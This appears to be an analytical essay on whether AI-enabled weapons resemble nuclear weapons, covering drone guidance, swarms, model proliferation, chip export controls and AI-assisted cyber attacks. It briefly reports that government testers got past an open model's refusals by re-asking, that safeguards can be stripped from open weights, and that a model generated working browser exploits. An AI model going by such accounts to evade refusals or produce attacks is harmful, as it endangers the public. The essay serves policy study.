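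Guards and locks increasingly depend on computers, which makes the low nuclear rating harder to separate from the high cyber rating. Well-run sites keep their critical control systems off outside networks and use several independent layers of protection, so a hacker who defeated one layer would still face the others. Someone would also have to enter the building and carry the material out.

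## What an AI-enabled weapon is and how much it can destroy

AI-enabled weapons are comparable to nuclear weapons only if they have a similar strategic effect. The category is too broad to judge as a whole, because it would include both a single guided drone and a force of 100,000 autonomous ones.

### Five uses of AI in weapons

The simplest use of AI in a weapon is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone over the last part of its flight to a target that a person has already picked. An autonomous weapon also picks the target. As the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains in *Defining Autonomy*, the American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the human's role in targeting. It does not require AI, and an anti-tank mine comes close to meeting it. AI lets a weapon move around and search for targets, which a mine cannot do.

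A swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020) distinguishes swarms from drones "en masse", whose movements humans coordinate directly or program in advance.

Software can also support targeting without running on a weapon. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images and reports from the public into a shared picture of the battlefield. The American Maven Smart System gathers intelligence for targeting. CSIS wants the official definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software once it can choose targets and order attacks.

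AI can also help people design weapons that are not AI-enabled, such as a chemical weapon that contains no software.

| Use of AI | What the software does | What people still do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Steers to a chosen target | Fly the drone, find and choose the target | VGI-9 and other Ukrainian modules |
| Autonomous target selection | Finds a target and attacks it | Decide when and where to launch | Russia's V2U drone |
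| Swarm | Coordinates the drones' movements and tasks | Set the mission and, in some designs, approve attacks | Israel's use in 2021, small Ukrainian experiments |
| Targeting support | Combines information and helps to identify targets | Approve and carry out the strikes | Delta, Maven |
| Weapon design | Helps with research and engineering | Build, test and use the weapon | General AI models, simulation software |

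The V2U, a Russian drone, is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in regular use. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us found no parts for a link to an operator, but they found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The drones flew under jamming, selected targets and seemed to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Bondar also reports civilian casualties. The lack of a radio is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it is little help in judging how well the software distinguishes a military truck from a bus.

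In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Yet *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. Both can be true if "end-to-end" means working out a whole mission from a goal, because a drone can meet the American definition by doing much less.

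More weapons are becoming autonomous to some degree. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, though the drones over Kyiv may not have done so. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, but relied on a map that people had drawn. *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine's Achilles brigade tested AI navigation for a ground robot in combat. With this kind of navigation, people still choose the target.

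Most drone attacks still take a lot of human work. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Long-range strikes need more preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit targets more than 1,000 km away, said each mission came with a plan of 15 to 20 pages. So far, AI has replaced people mainly in the last moments of an attack.

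### What terminal guidance adds

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching live video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer can drown out both. Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just as the drone closes in. Hills and buildings can block the signal too. Even without jamming, a delay of two or three seconds makes it hard to hit a moving vehicle.

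CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, explains how terminal guidance gets around jamming. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, identifies it on the screen and flips a switch to hand control to a small onboard computer before the drone comes within the jammer's range. One algorithm follows the target from image to image, and another controls the flight. The drone needs no further commands, so it can continue without a radio link. In combat, the software can recognise targets from about one kilometre away on average, which leaves several hundred metres to spare before the jamming starts.

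The pilot still has to fly the drone close enough to see the target, and jammers with a longer range may prevent that. Fog, camouflage and decoys can also defeat the camera. A drone can avoid jamming without any AI if it receives the pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds behind it.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The figures come from interviews, and several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of those companies sell the technology, and nobody compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. CSIS also describes the increase as three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent but is too low for a starting rate of 10 or 15 percent.

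The improvement depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a rate of 75 percent would be only 1.5 to 2.5 times better for them. Success here means only that the drone lands within the "reasonable radius" operators expect, which is usually close enough to hit the tank but not necessarily the part where a small charge would destroy it.

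At these success rates, a guidance module could lower the cost per arrival even though it makes each drone more expensive. Suppose a drone costs $500 and is lost whether or not it arrives. At a 15 percent success rate, each arrival takes 6.7 drones on average and costs about $3,300. If a guidance module adds $300 and raises the rate to 75 percent, each arrival costs about $1,070. The $300 is an assumption that falls between two published prices. CSIS gives $50 to $100 for a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, and Choussat (2026), a newer essay on drones as weapons of mass destruction, gives about $500.

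| Pilot and equipment | Cost per drone | Success rate | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | $500 | 15% | $3,300 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no module | $500 | 30–50% | $1,000–1,670 |
| Module at $50–100 | $550–600 | 75% | $730–800 |
| Module at $300 | $800 | 75% | $1,070 |
| Module at $500 | $1,000 | 75% | $1,330 |

The module would save money for an ordinary pilot at any price below $2,000, and for a pilot who already succeeds half the time at any price below $250. These sums leave out the crew's time. Counting it would favour the module, because fewer attempts also mean fewer people exposed to enemy fire. The sums also leave out the enemy's response. Choussat wrote in July 2026 that 75 percent of some types of drone still never reach their targets.

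The main benefit of terminal guidance may be that it makes ordinary crews more effective. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so an army with few experienced pilots has more to gain than one with many. But hitting tanks more cheaply has far less strategic effect than a nuclear bomb.

### The case for swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt and kill people. A salesman in the film claims that $25 million worth of the drones could wipe out half a city. Kallenborn quotes Russell as saying that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want".

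This is less true of rifles, because every rifle needs someone to fire it. A commander who wants to use 100,000 rifles has to recruit, train and feed 100,000 people, some of whom may refuse an order to kill civilians. If drones needed no individual operators, a small staff could launch an attack that once required an army. Russell's argument therefore depends on removing the three to six people behind each strike, which terminal guidance alone does not do.

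The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no agreed definition, and Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 definitions in use within the American government alone. He instead asks what sets nuclear, biological and chemical weapons apart from others, and considers the harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they injure people.

Kallenborn argues that a large enough swarm, such as 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, could do enough harm to pass any threshold. He also argues that fully autonomous swarms cannot be trusted to spare civilians, because their software could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or recognise that a soldier was wounded. Swarms do not injure people in a new way, since they carry ordinary explosives and guns. Kallenborn concludes that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they are fully autonomous, but not if they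 are under meaningful human control.

One weakness of the argument about harm is that ten thousand ordinary aircraft with large bombs would pass the same threshold, yet few people call aircraft weapons of mass destruction. The argument about civilians distinguishes swarms from other weapons better, but it depends on the limits of software in 2020. Better recognition software could weaken the case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction while making them more useful to an army. Even then, a government that wanted to kill civilians could ignore the software.

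Kallenborn's evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge is also incomplete. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he points out that Intel went from flying 100 drones together in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. Drones in aerial displays normally follow preprogrammed paths, so by his own definition they are drones en masse. The displays show that one operator can launch thousands of drones, but not that the drones could cooperate against an enemy.

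Militaries have made some progress on real drone swarms. In *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn counts Israel's use of one in May 2021 as the first in combat. He also says that swarms need a strong industrial base. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukraine had carried out small experiments but had not fielded drones that communicate, decide and adapt together.

### Scharre's reply

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dismissed the film as science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that the film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise huge coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from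 "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

In a passage quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell and three colleagues argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". They also feared that an arms race would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to groups without such ties. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre expected armed groups to launch larger and more autonomous drone attacks, and eventually to use swarms, but doubted that they would cause mass destruction.

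The argument remains unsettled. Governments now mass-produce small armed drones but use them mainly as battlefield weapons. Ukraine alone built nearly two million in 2024. Defences stop a large share of attacks but are far from complete. Two of Scharre's four points concern terrorists, so they are not evidence against a state building such a force.

Choussat argues that the slow progress of autonomy on the battlefield is misleading. An army's drones have to tell friends from enemies, see through camouflage and hit armoured vehicles where they are weak. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would need none of these abilities. Choussat therefore thinks the remaining obstacles are mostly ethics and the lack of a military reason to build such weapons, and expects large swarms to become available to everyone, whether in 5, 10 or 15 years.

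Indiscriminate attacks need less sophisticated software, but the drones would still have to reach their targets. Choussat says an FPV drone with explosives usually flies for only about 15 minutes. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, the larger V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h, which limits its range to about 60 km. A distant attacker would need ships, aircraft or missiles to carry the drones, losing much of the advantage of a cheap weapon. The attacker would also have to store, charge, transport and launch tens of thousands of drones without being noticed.

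Defenders have many options, including guns, nets, lasers, microwave weapons and other drones. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. An autonomous drone can keep operating if it loses contact with its operator, but if the drones in a swarm communicate, defenders could try to jam those signals too. Choussat doubts that any of these defences could cover a whole city, which seems right. Partial protection would still force the attacker to send more drones.

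### One nuclear weapon against many drones

An FPV drone usually carries about a kilogram of explosive. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT, so an attacker would need around 18 million drones to match it, nine times what Ukraine built in 2024. Nuclear weapons range from 20 tons to 50 million tons of TNT, according to Kallenborn, and 20,000 small drones could match the smallest. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he compares drone swarms to chemical weapons and "potentially low-yield nuclear weapons", but he has also conceded that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons.

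Comparing energy alone exaggerates a nuclear bomb's advantage. A single large explosion releases far more energy at its centre than is needed to destroy everything there. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. By that rule, about 69,000 evenly spaced one-kilogram charges would expose the same area to the same peak pressure as a single 18,000-ton explosion. They would do much less damage, because the pressure from a small charge lasts much less time. They would produce no nuclear fallout.

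Drones can seek out people instead of covering the ground between them, so deaths may be a fairer measure than area. By Kallenborn's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed between 90,000 and 146,000 people. If every drone that arrived killed one person, which is a generous assumption, the same number would have to arrive to match that toll. That number is not absurd, since Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but Ukraine spreads them over weeks and along a very long front, and has a large army to operate them.

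A nuclear bomb does most of its damage within seconds. A drone attack would probably last much longer, giving people time to shelter and defenders time to respond. In October 2025 alone, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, according to CSIS. At roughly 50 kg of explosive each, they carried about 265 tonnes, more than ten times the smallest nuclear yield. The attacks caused a great deal of suffering but did not force Ukraine to give in. Most of those drones were not autonomous weapons, and better ones might do more harm, but the attacks show that a given quantity of explosive can achieve much less when it is spread over a month than when it goes off all at once.

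Drones with the same software may all fail in the same fog or fall for the same decoy, and a defender who finds one weakness could stop most of them at once. If 10,000 drones each had an independent 75 percent chance of arriving, the total would almost always fall within about 100 of 7,500, but shared faults make it harder to predict. Nuclear missiles can share faults too, but a state needs only a few to get through.

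Kallenborn thinks drone swarms would be effective at causing mass casualties but poor as strategic deterrents, because an opponent might reasonably expect to stop them. A government could demonstrate its swarm to make the threat more convincing, but that would also help the opponent prepare, which is much less of a problem with nuclear weapons.

Choussat sees more deterrent value in swarms, particularly for weaker states that want to threaten a superpower. Drones are easier to control than a disease and could threaten a city more dependably than chemical weapons. A leader could also send a few drones before sending thousands, which may make the threat easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war. Swarms would give such a state a serious means of coercion, but only the superpower could respond with nuclear weapons.

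On present evidence, a large autonomous force might cause about as many casualties as a small nuclear weapon under favourable conditions. Nobody has shown that it could do so as quickly or dependably, and a high death toll alone would not show that its strategic effect was comparable.

### All-or-nothing and gradual strategic value

A state's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once and has enormous political consequences, even if the weapon is old and crude. The military value of AI rises with how well it performs, as with the machine gun or electricity, and with how much of it a state can use. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) uses this contrast to argue against governing AI through institutions modelled on nuclear ones.

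A single nuclear bomb may be enough to make an invader hesitate, while a single autonomous drone changes almost nothing. The number and type of bombs also matter, since one untested bomb that an enemy could destroy on the ground protects a state less than a hundred bombs on submarines would. A state with 10,000 autonomous drones is stronger than one with 1,000, but there is no obvious number at which its enemies would have to treat it as they treat a nuclear power.

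By contrast, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* predicts that the first country to build software that can direct a whole autonomous force will gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power, which it says lasted a generation. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. CSIS's account of Delta also suggests more gradual progress. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and gained functions one at a time as needs arose during the war.

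If much more advanced AI could do years of weapons research in months, a state might suddenly gain attacks and defences that its rivals could not answer, perhaps including ways to find and destroy their nuclear forces. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. AI has advanced a great deal since that judgement in June 2025, so the possibility deserves more weight now. Faster research would still not put weapons in the field immediately, because factories would have to produce them and armed forces would have to learn to use them.

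A decisive advantage of this kind would come from being far ahead in AI and would shrink as others obtained similar AI, which also weakens the fear that many actors will acquire it. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, can protect its owner even against an enemy with many more. The AI most likely to match the bomb's strategic effect might therefore do so for only one or two states. Many others could acquire drones, but these would add to their power only incrementally.

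## Whether the software can be withheld

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can watch and withhold the inputs of AI-enabled weapons as inspectors and suppliers do with fissile material. Whether this is true of software depends on the kind. A drone that steers itself onto a truck uses a small vision model, a program that recognises or follows objects in camera images. The AI that could speed up weapons research or break into computer networks is a large general model, which takes far more computing power to build.

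### Small vision models

Terminal guidance software only has to follow a target that the pilot has already picked. Researchers have published methods for this for decades, along with trained models that recognise cars, people and other everyday objects, because carmakers and camera makers want them too. Some of these models are small enough to email. An engineer can adapt one to new objects on a good home computer, so limits on data-centre chips make no difference.

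Suitable training images are harder to get. A model trained on street photographs will probably do badly at recognizing camouflaged vehicles from above. Armies at war collect such footage every day, so their software is better than that of a group that has never flown a drone in combat. But footage can be copied too, and an attacker whose targets are ordinary cars or people hardly needs combat footage.

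AI Frontiers argues that if freely available models are good enough for core military functions, including autonomous systems, states have far less reason to stockpile advanced chips. Freely available small vision models already seem good enough to guide most of today's drones, so any real chance of withholding these drones lies in restricting their hardware.

### How large models spread

Building a leading general model takes thousands of specialised chips, so only a few companies can do it. Others can still obtain such a model, or something close to it, in several ways.

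The simplest way for the software to spread is for the developer to publish the model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why nobody can undo this. A company that keeps its weights private can look for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on machines that nobody monitors. The safeguards on the open models that AISI tested were already weak. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past most refusals by asking again.

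Few companies publish models near the top of the field, and most of them are Chinese, so a small number of decisions could in principle close this route. Every one of these companies would have to stop, though, because a model published by one company is available to everyone. Companies have changed their policies in both directions. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recounts that Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved away from them, while Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

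A thief also needs to succeed only once. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Reading a company's messages is easier than stealing its model, but they also worry about insiders and about security measures that slow down work. A company in a race therefore has a reason to accept weak security.

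A rival can imitate a model without seeing its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which developers usually call distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model.

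Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A copy of R1 with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which makes weapons harder to control, because someone who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need a model with broad ability. Developers can respond by keeping their strongest models private or offering them only to selected customers.

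The last route is to develop the methods independently, which is easier once somebody has shown that they work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built step-by-step reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Hatz describes a similar argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord expects that even security as strict as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind.

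### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by estimating how long ago the best closed models could first do what the best open-weight model does now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and AISI made its own in the summer of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

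| What the tests measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI, models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI, summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
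| Cyber skills, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Even so, every figure in the table is under a year, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

A few months can still matter when the leading models are improving quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out in June 2026, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI adds that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Some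 people also have access to better models that companies haven't released to the public, so open models are further behind the best AI in existence than these figures suggest.

It is also becoming cheaper to use a model of a given ability. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These figures are based on advertised prices and on tasks that were easy for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, so they may overstate how much the true cost of harder work has fallen.

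Training a capable model also takes less computation than it used to. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and scores 126 on the group's index of general ability. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scores 145. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

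### Chips compared with uranium

If developers can't keep the weights secret for long, governments might instead control the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

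The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of enriched uranium. According to AI Frontiers, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence for each sale of high-end chips, naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted buyers could skip some of the paperwork if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips with the declared inventory, helped by cameras that show tampering. Chips could report their location, and officials would verify the destruction of old ones. Satellite surveillance would help find undeclared data centres. These measures are close to the IAEA's system of accounts,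 seals and inspections.

Because controlling chips alone is not enough, the plan would also have companies protect the weights of their most dangerous models from hackers and insiders, and build in safeguards against misuse by customers. All three measures are aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. The great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. Chips for Peace, a related proposal that Hatz reviews, would share the benefits of AI widely while limiting access to chips for states that stayed outside the agreement, a bargain modelled on nuclear energy.

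The six tests for a choke point give different results for the chips, the weights and the small models on drones.

| Test | Advanced AI chips | Weights of large models | Small vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Yes for training a leading model, no for guiding a drone | Yes for any use of the model | Yes for guidance by camera |
| No substitute | Partly: older chips, rented chips and better methods help | No: a rival model follows within months | No: many models do the job |
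| Few producers | Yes, for now | Partly: few companies are near the top | No |
| Detection | Partly: large data centres are visible, single servers are not | No | No |
| Distinguishability | No | No | No |
| No free copying | Yes | No | No |

Chips are much easier to control than software, but they are easier to substitute for than fissile material, and their civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart. An AI developer with fewer chips can use better methods or wait longer. The same chips can train a customer-service assistant or a model that designs weapons, so inspectors who counted every chip in a building would not know what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect the work on site and report only whether it broke the rules, but they call this speculative.

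Chips are also better compared to centrifuges than to uranium, because they produce the weights. Confiscating chips would not delete a model already trained on them, just as bombing a centrifuge plant does not reverse the enrichment it has already done. Each additional bomb requires more enriched uranium, but a trained model can be copied indefinitely.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. A tracking system that reliably detected a missing shipment of a thousand chips could interfere with training, but it would have to be precise enough to detect eight missing chips to stop somebody from running one copy of that model.

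The best reply is that one copy of the software is of limited use to a state. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on how many AI systems it can run as well as how good they are, and each running copy needs chips. A government with a few smuggled servers could get advice on many subjects, but it could not run an enormous automated research programme. This is a good argument for controlling chips to limit what states can do with AI on a large scale. It is much weaker for a small group, which may need only one copy that gives good advice.

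### Smuggling and the chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that the company had complied with the law, but that its chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled."

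Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had tried to check the shipments, which often sat in boxes for weeks or months, and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

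*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) gives more of Megaspeed's history, relying partly on the New York Times. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity and three weeks after Washington banned sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on a do-not-sell list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the most important unanswered question is how many chips reached China.

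No outside body was counting Megaspeed's chips as the IAEA had counted Iran's uranium before the bombing. The seller did the inspections and stood to lose money if it found something wrong. The case is therefore better evidence that governments haven't built a system for tracking chips than that such a system couldn't work. Nuclear suppliers also had early failures and tightened their rules afterwards.

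American policy both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some powerful chips to China by having officials consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents case by case. The conditions listed in the Federal Register include adequate supply for American buyers, security procedures at the recipient and independent testing in the United States.

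In November the same agency tightened the rules. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) links the change to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule also restricts renting by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

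The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, rates just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those chips could do the calculations used to train GLM-4.7 in about five and a half months. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that GPT-5 took 15 times as many calculations, which would keep the same chips busy for about seven years. The threshold would seriously hinder a company trying to match the leaders from one data centre, but not a company willing to stay some way behind them.

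McGuire welcomes the rule but says Chinese-owned firms inside the United States can still buy the chips without a licence. He expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. They include the AI Overwatch Act, which would write into law at least 18 months of limits on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking machines.

The United States has moved away from controlling exports of model weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have placed export controls on some weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally removed the category. The January rule would have done little about models that developers publish for anyone to download.

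American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, while *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mostly on keeping AI from terrorists and small hostile states. The two aims overlap because Chinese companies publish most of the best open models. If a shortage of chips slows those companies, it also slows everyone who relies on their models. If they keep up anyway, chip controls give no protection against a group that downloads their models without trying to buy restricted chips.

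Epoch AI thinks the shortage of computing does slow Chinese companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with a tenth of the computing can copy ideas and distil models, but Epoch AI doubts that this makes up the whole difference, partly because the leaders can copy ideas too. In April 2026 it thought the gap between Chinese and American computing was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but it was much less sure about what would happen after that. Models that fall behind the leaders can still become very useful. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, thought GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do much of the same programming and other multi-step work that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

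AI Frontiers objects more broadly that withholding chips gives other countries a reason to build their own, so controls on a general-purpose technology delay its spread but eventually stop working. That seems likely, though nuclear controls also worked by delay in many cases, and a few years matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast. The premise that nobody can withhold the inputs is therefore too strong for the most advanced AI. It becomes more accurate as a given level of ability gets older, and outsiders usually have something similar within a year.

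### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon consists entirely of software, so building one requires no scarce material. The political scientist Max Smeets nevertheless argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that the barriers to developing a capable cyber force were too high for many governments. Dozens of states had announced military cyber commands, but few had shown that they could do much with them. This suggests that a weapon may not spread widely even if it requires no scarce material.

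Smeets sorts what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. An exploit takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software, and tools are the programs the attacker runs once inside. Infrastructure covers the servers operators use to run an attack and the networks they practise on. Smeets considers people the most important. Besides hackers, a force needs developers, testers, administrators, analysts who understand the target, and lawyers. Buying or borrowing an exploit helps less than it appears to, because the exploit may stop working as soon as the target updates its software, and the force then has to find another.

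AI has reduced the difficulty of finding exploits more than it has reduced any other obstacle. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. The short life of an exploit matters less to an attacker who can replace it this cheaply.

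AI can also do some of the work of skilled staff. AISI tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, before stalling. A long attempt cost about $46. The test has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there would not prove that a model could get through a well-guarded network.

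The other obstacles have changed less. Attacking a particular power grid requires knowledge of its equipment, and some of that knowledge isn't in public documents. The attacker also has to choose targets that serve a military purpose, keep the attack from spreading to friendly countries, and coordinate it with the rest of the armed forces. AI can advise on all of this, but a government whose agencies don't cooperate will still have trouble acting on the advice. Of the obstacles on Smeets's list, AI has therefore removed much of the difficulty with exploits and tools and part of the shortage of people. It has helped less with infrastructure and least with organisation.

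This makes cyber weapons a mixed precedent for the argument about AI-enabled weapons. For years, cyber weapons spread more slowly than their lack of physical ingredients would suggest, because skill and organisation were scarce. But large models increasingly supply that skill, and open models supply it to anyone with enough computing power.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag is currently four to seven months. A browser company can deliver a repair to most of its users in that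 time, but a hospital with old equipment and few technicians may not be able to install one that quickly.

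## Whether the robots can be withheld

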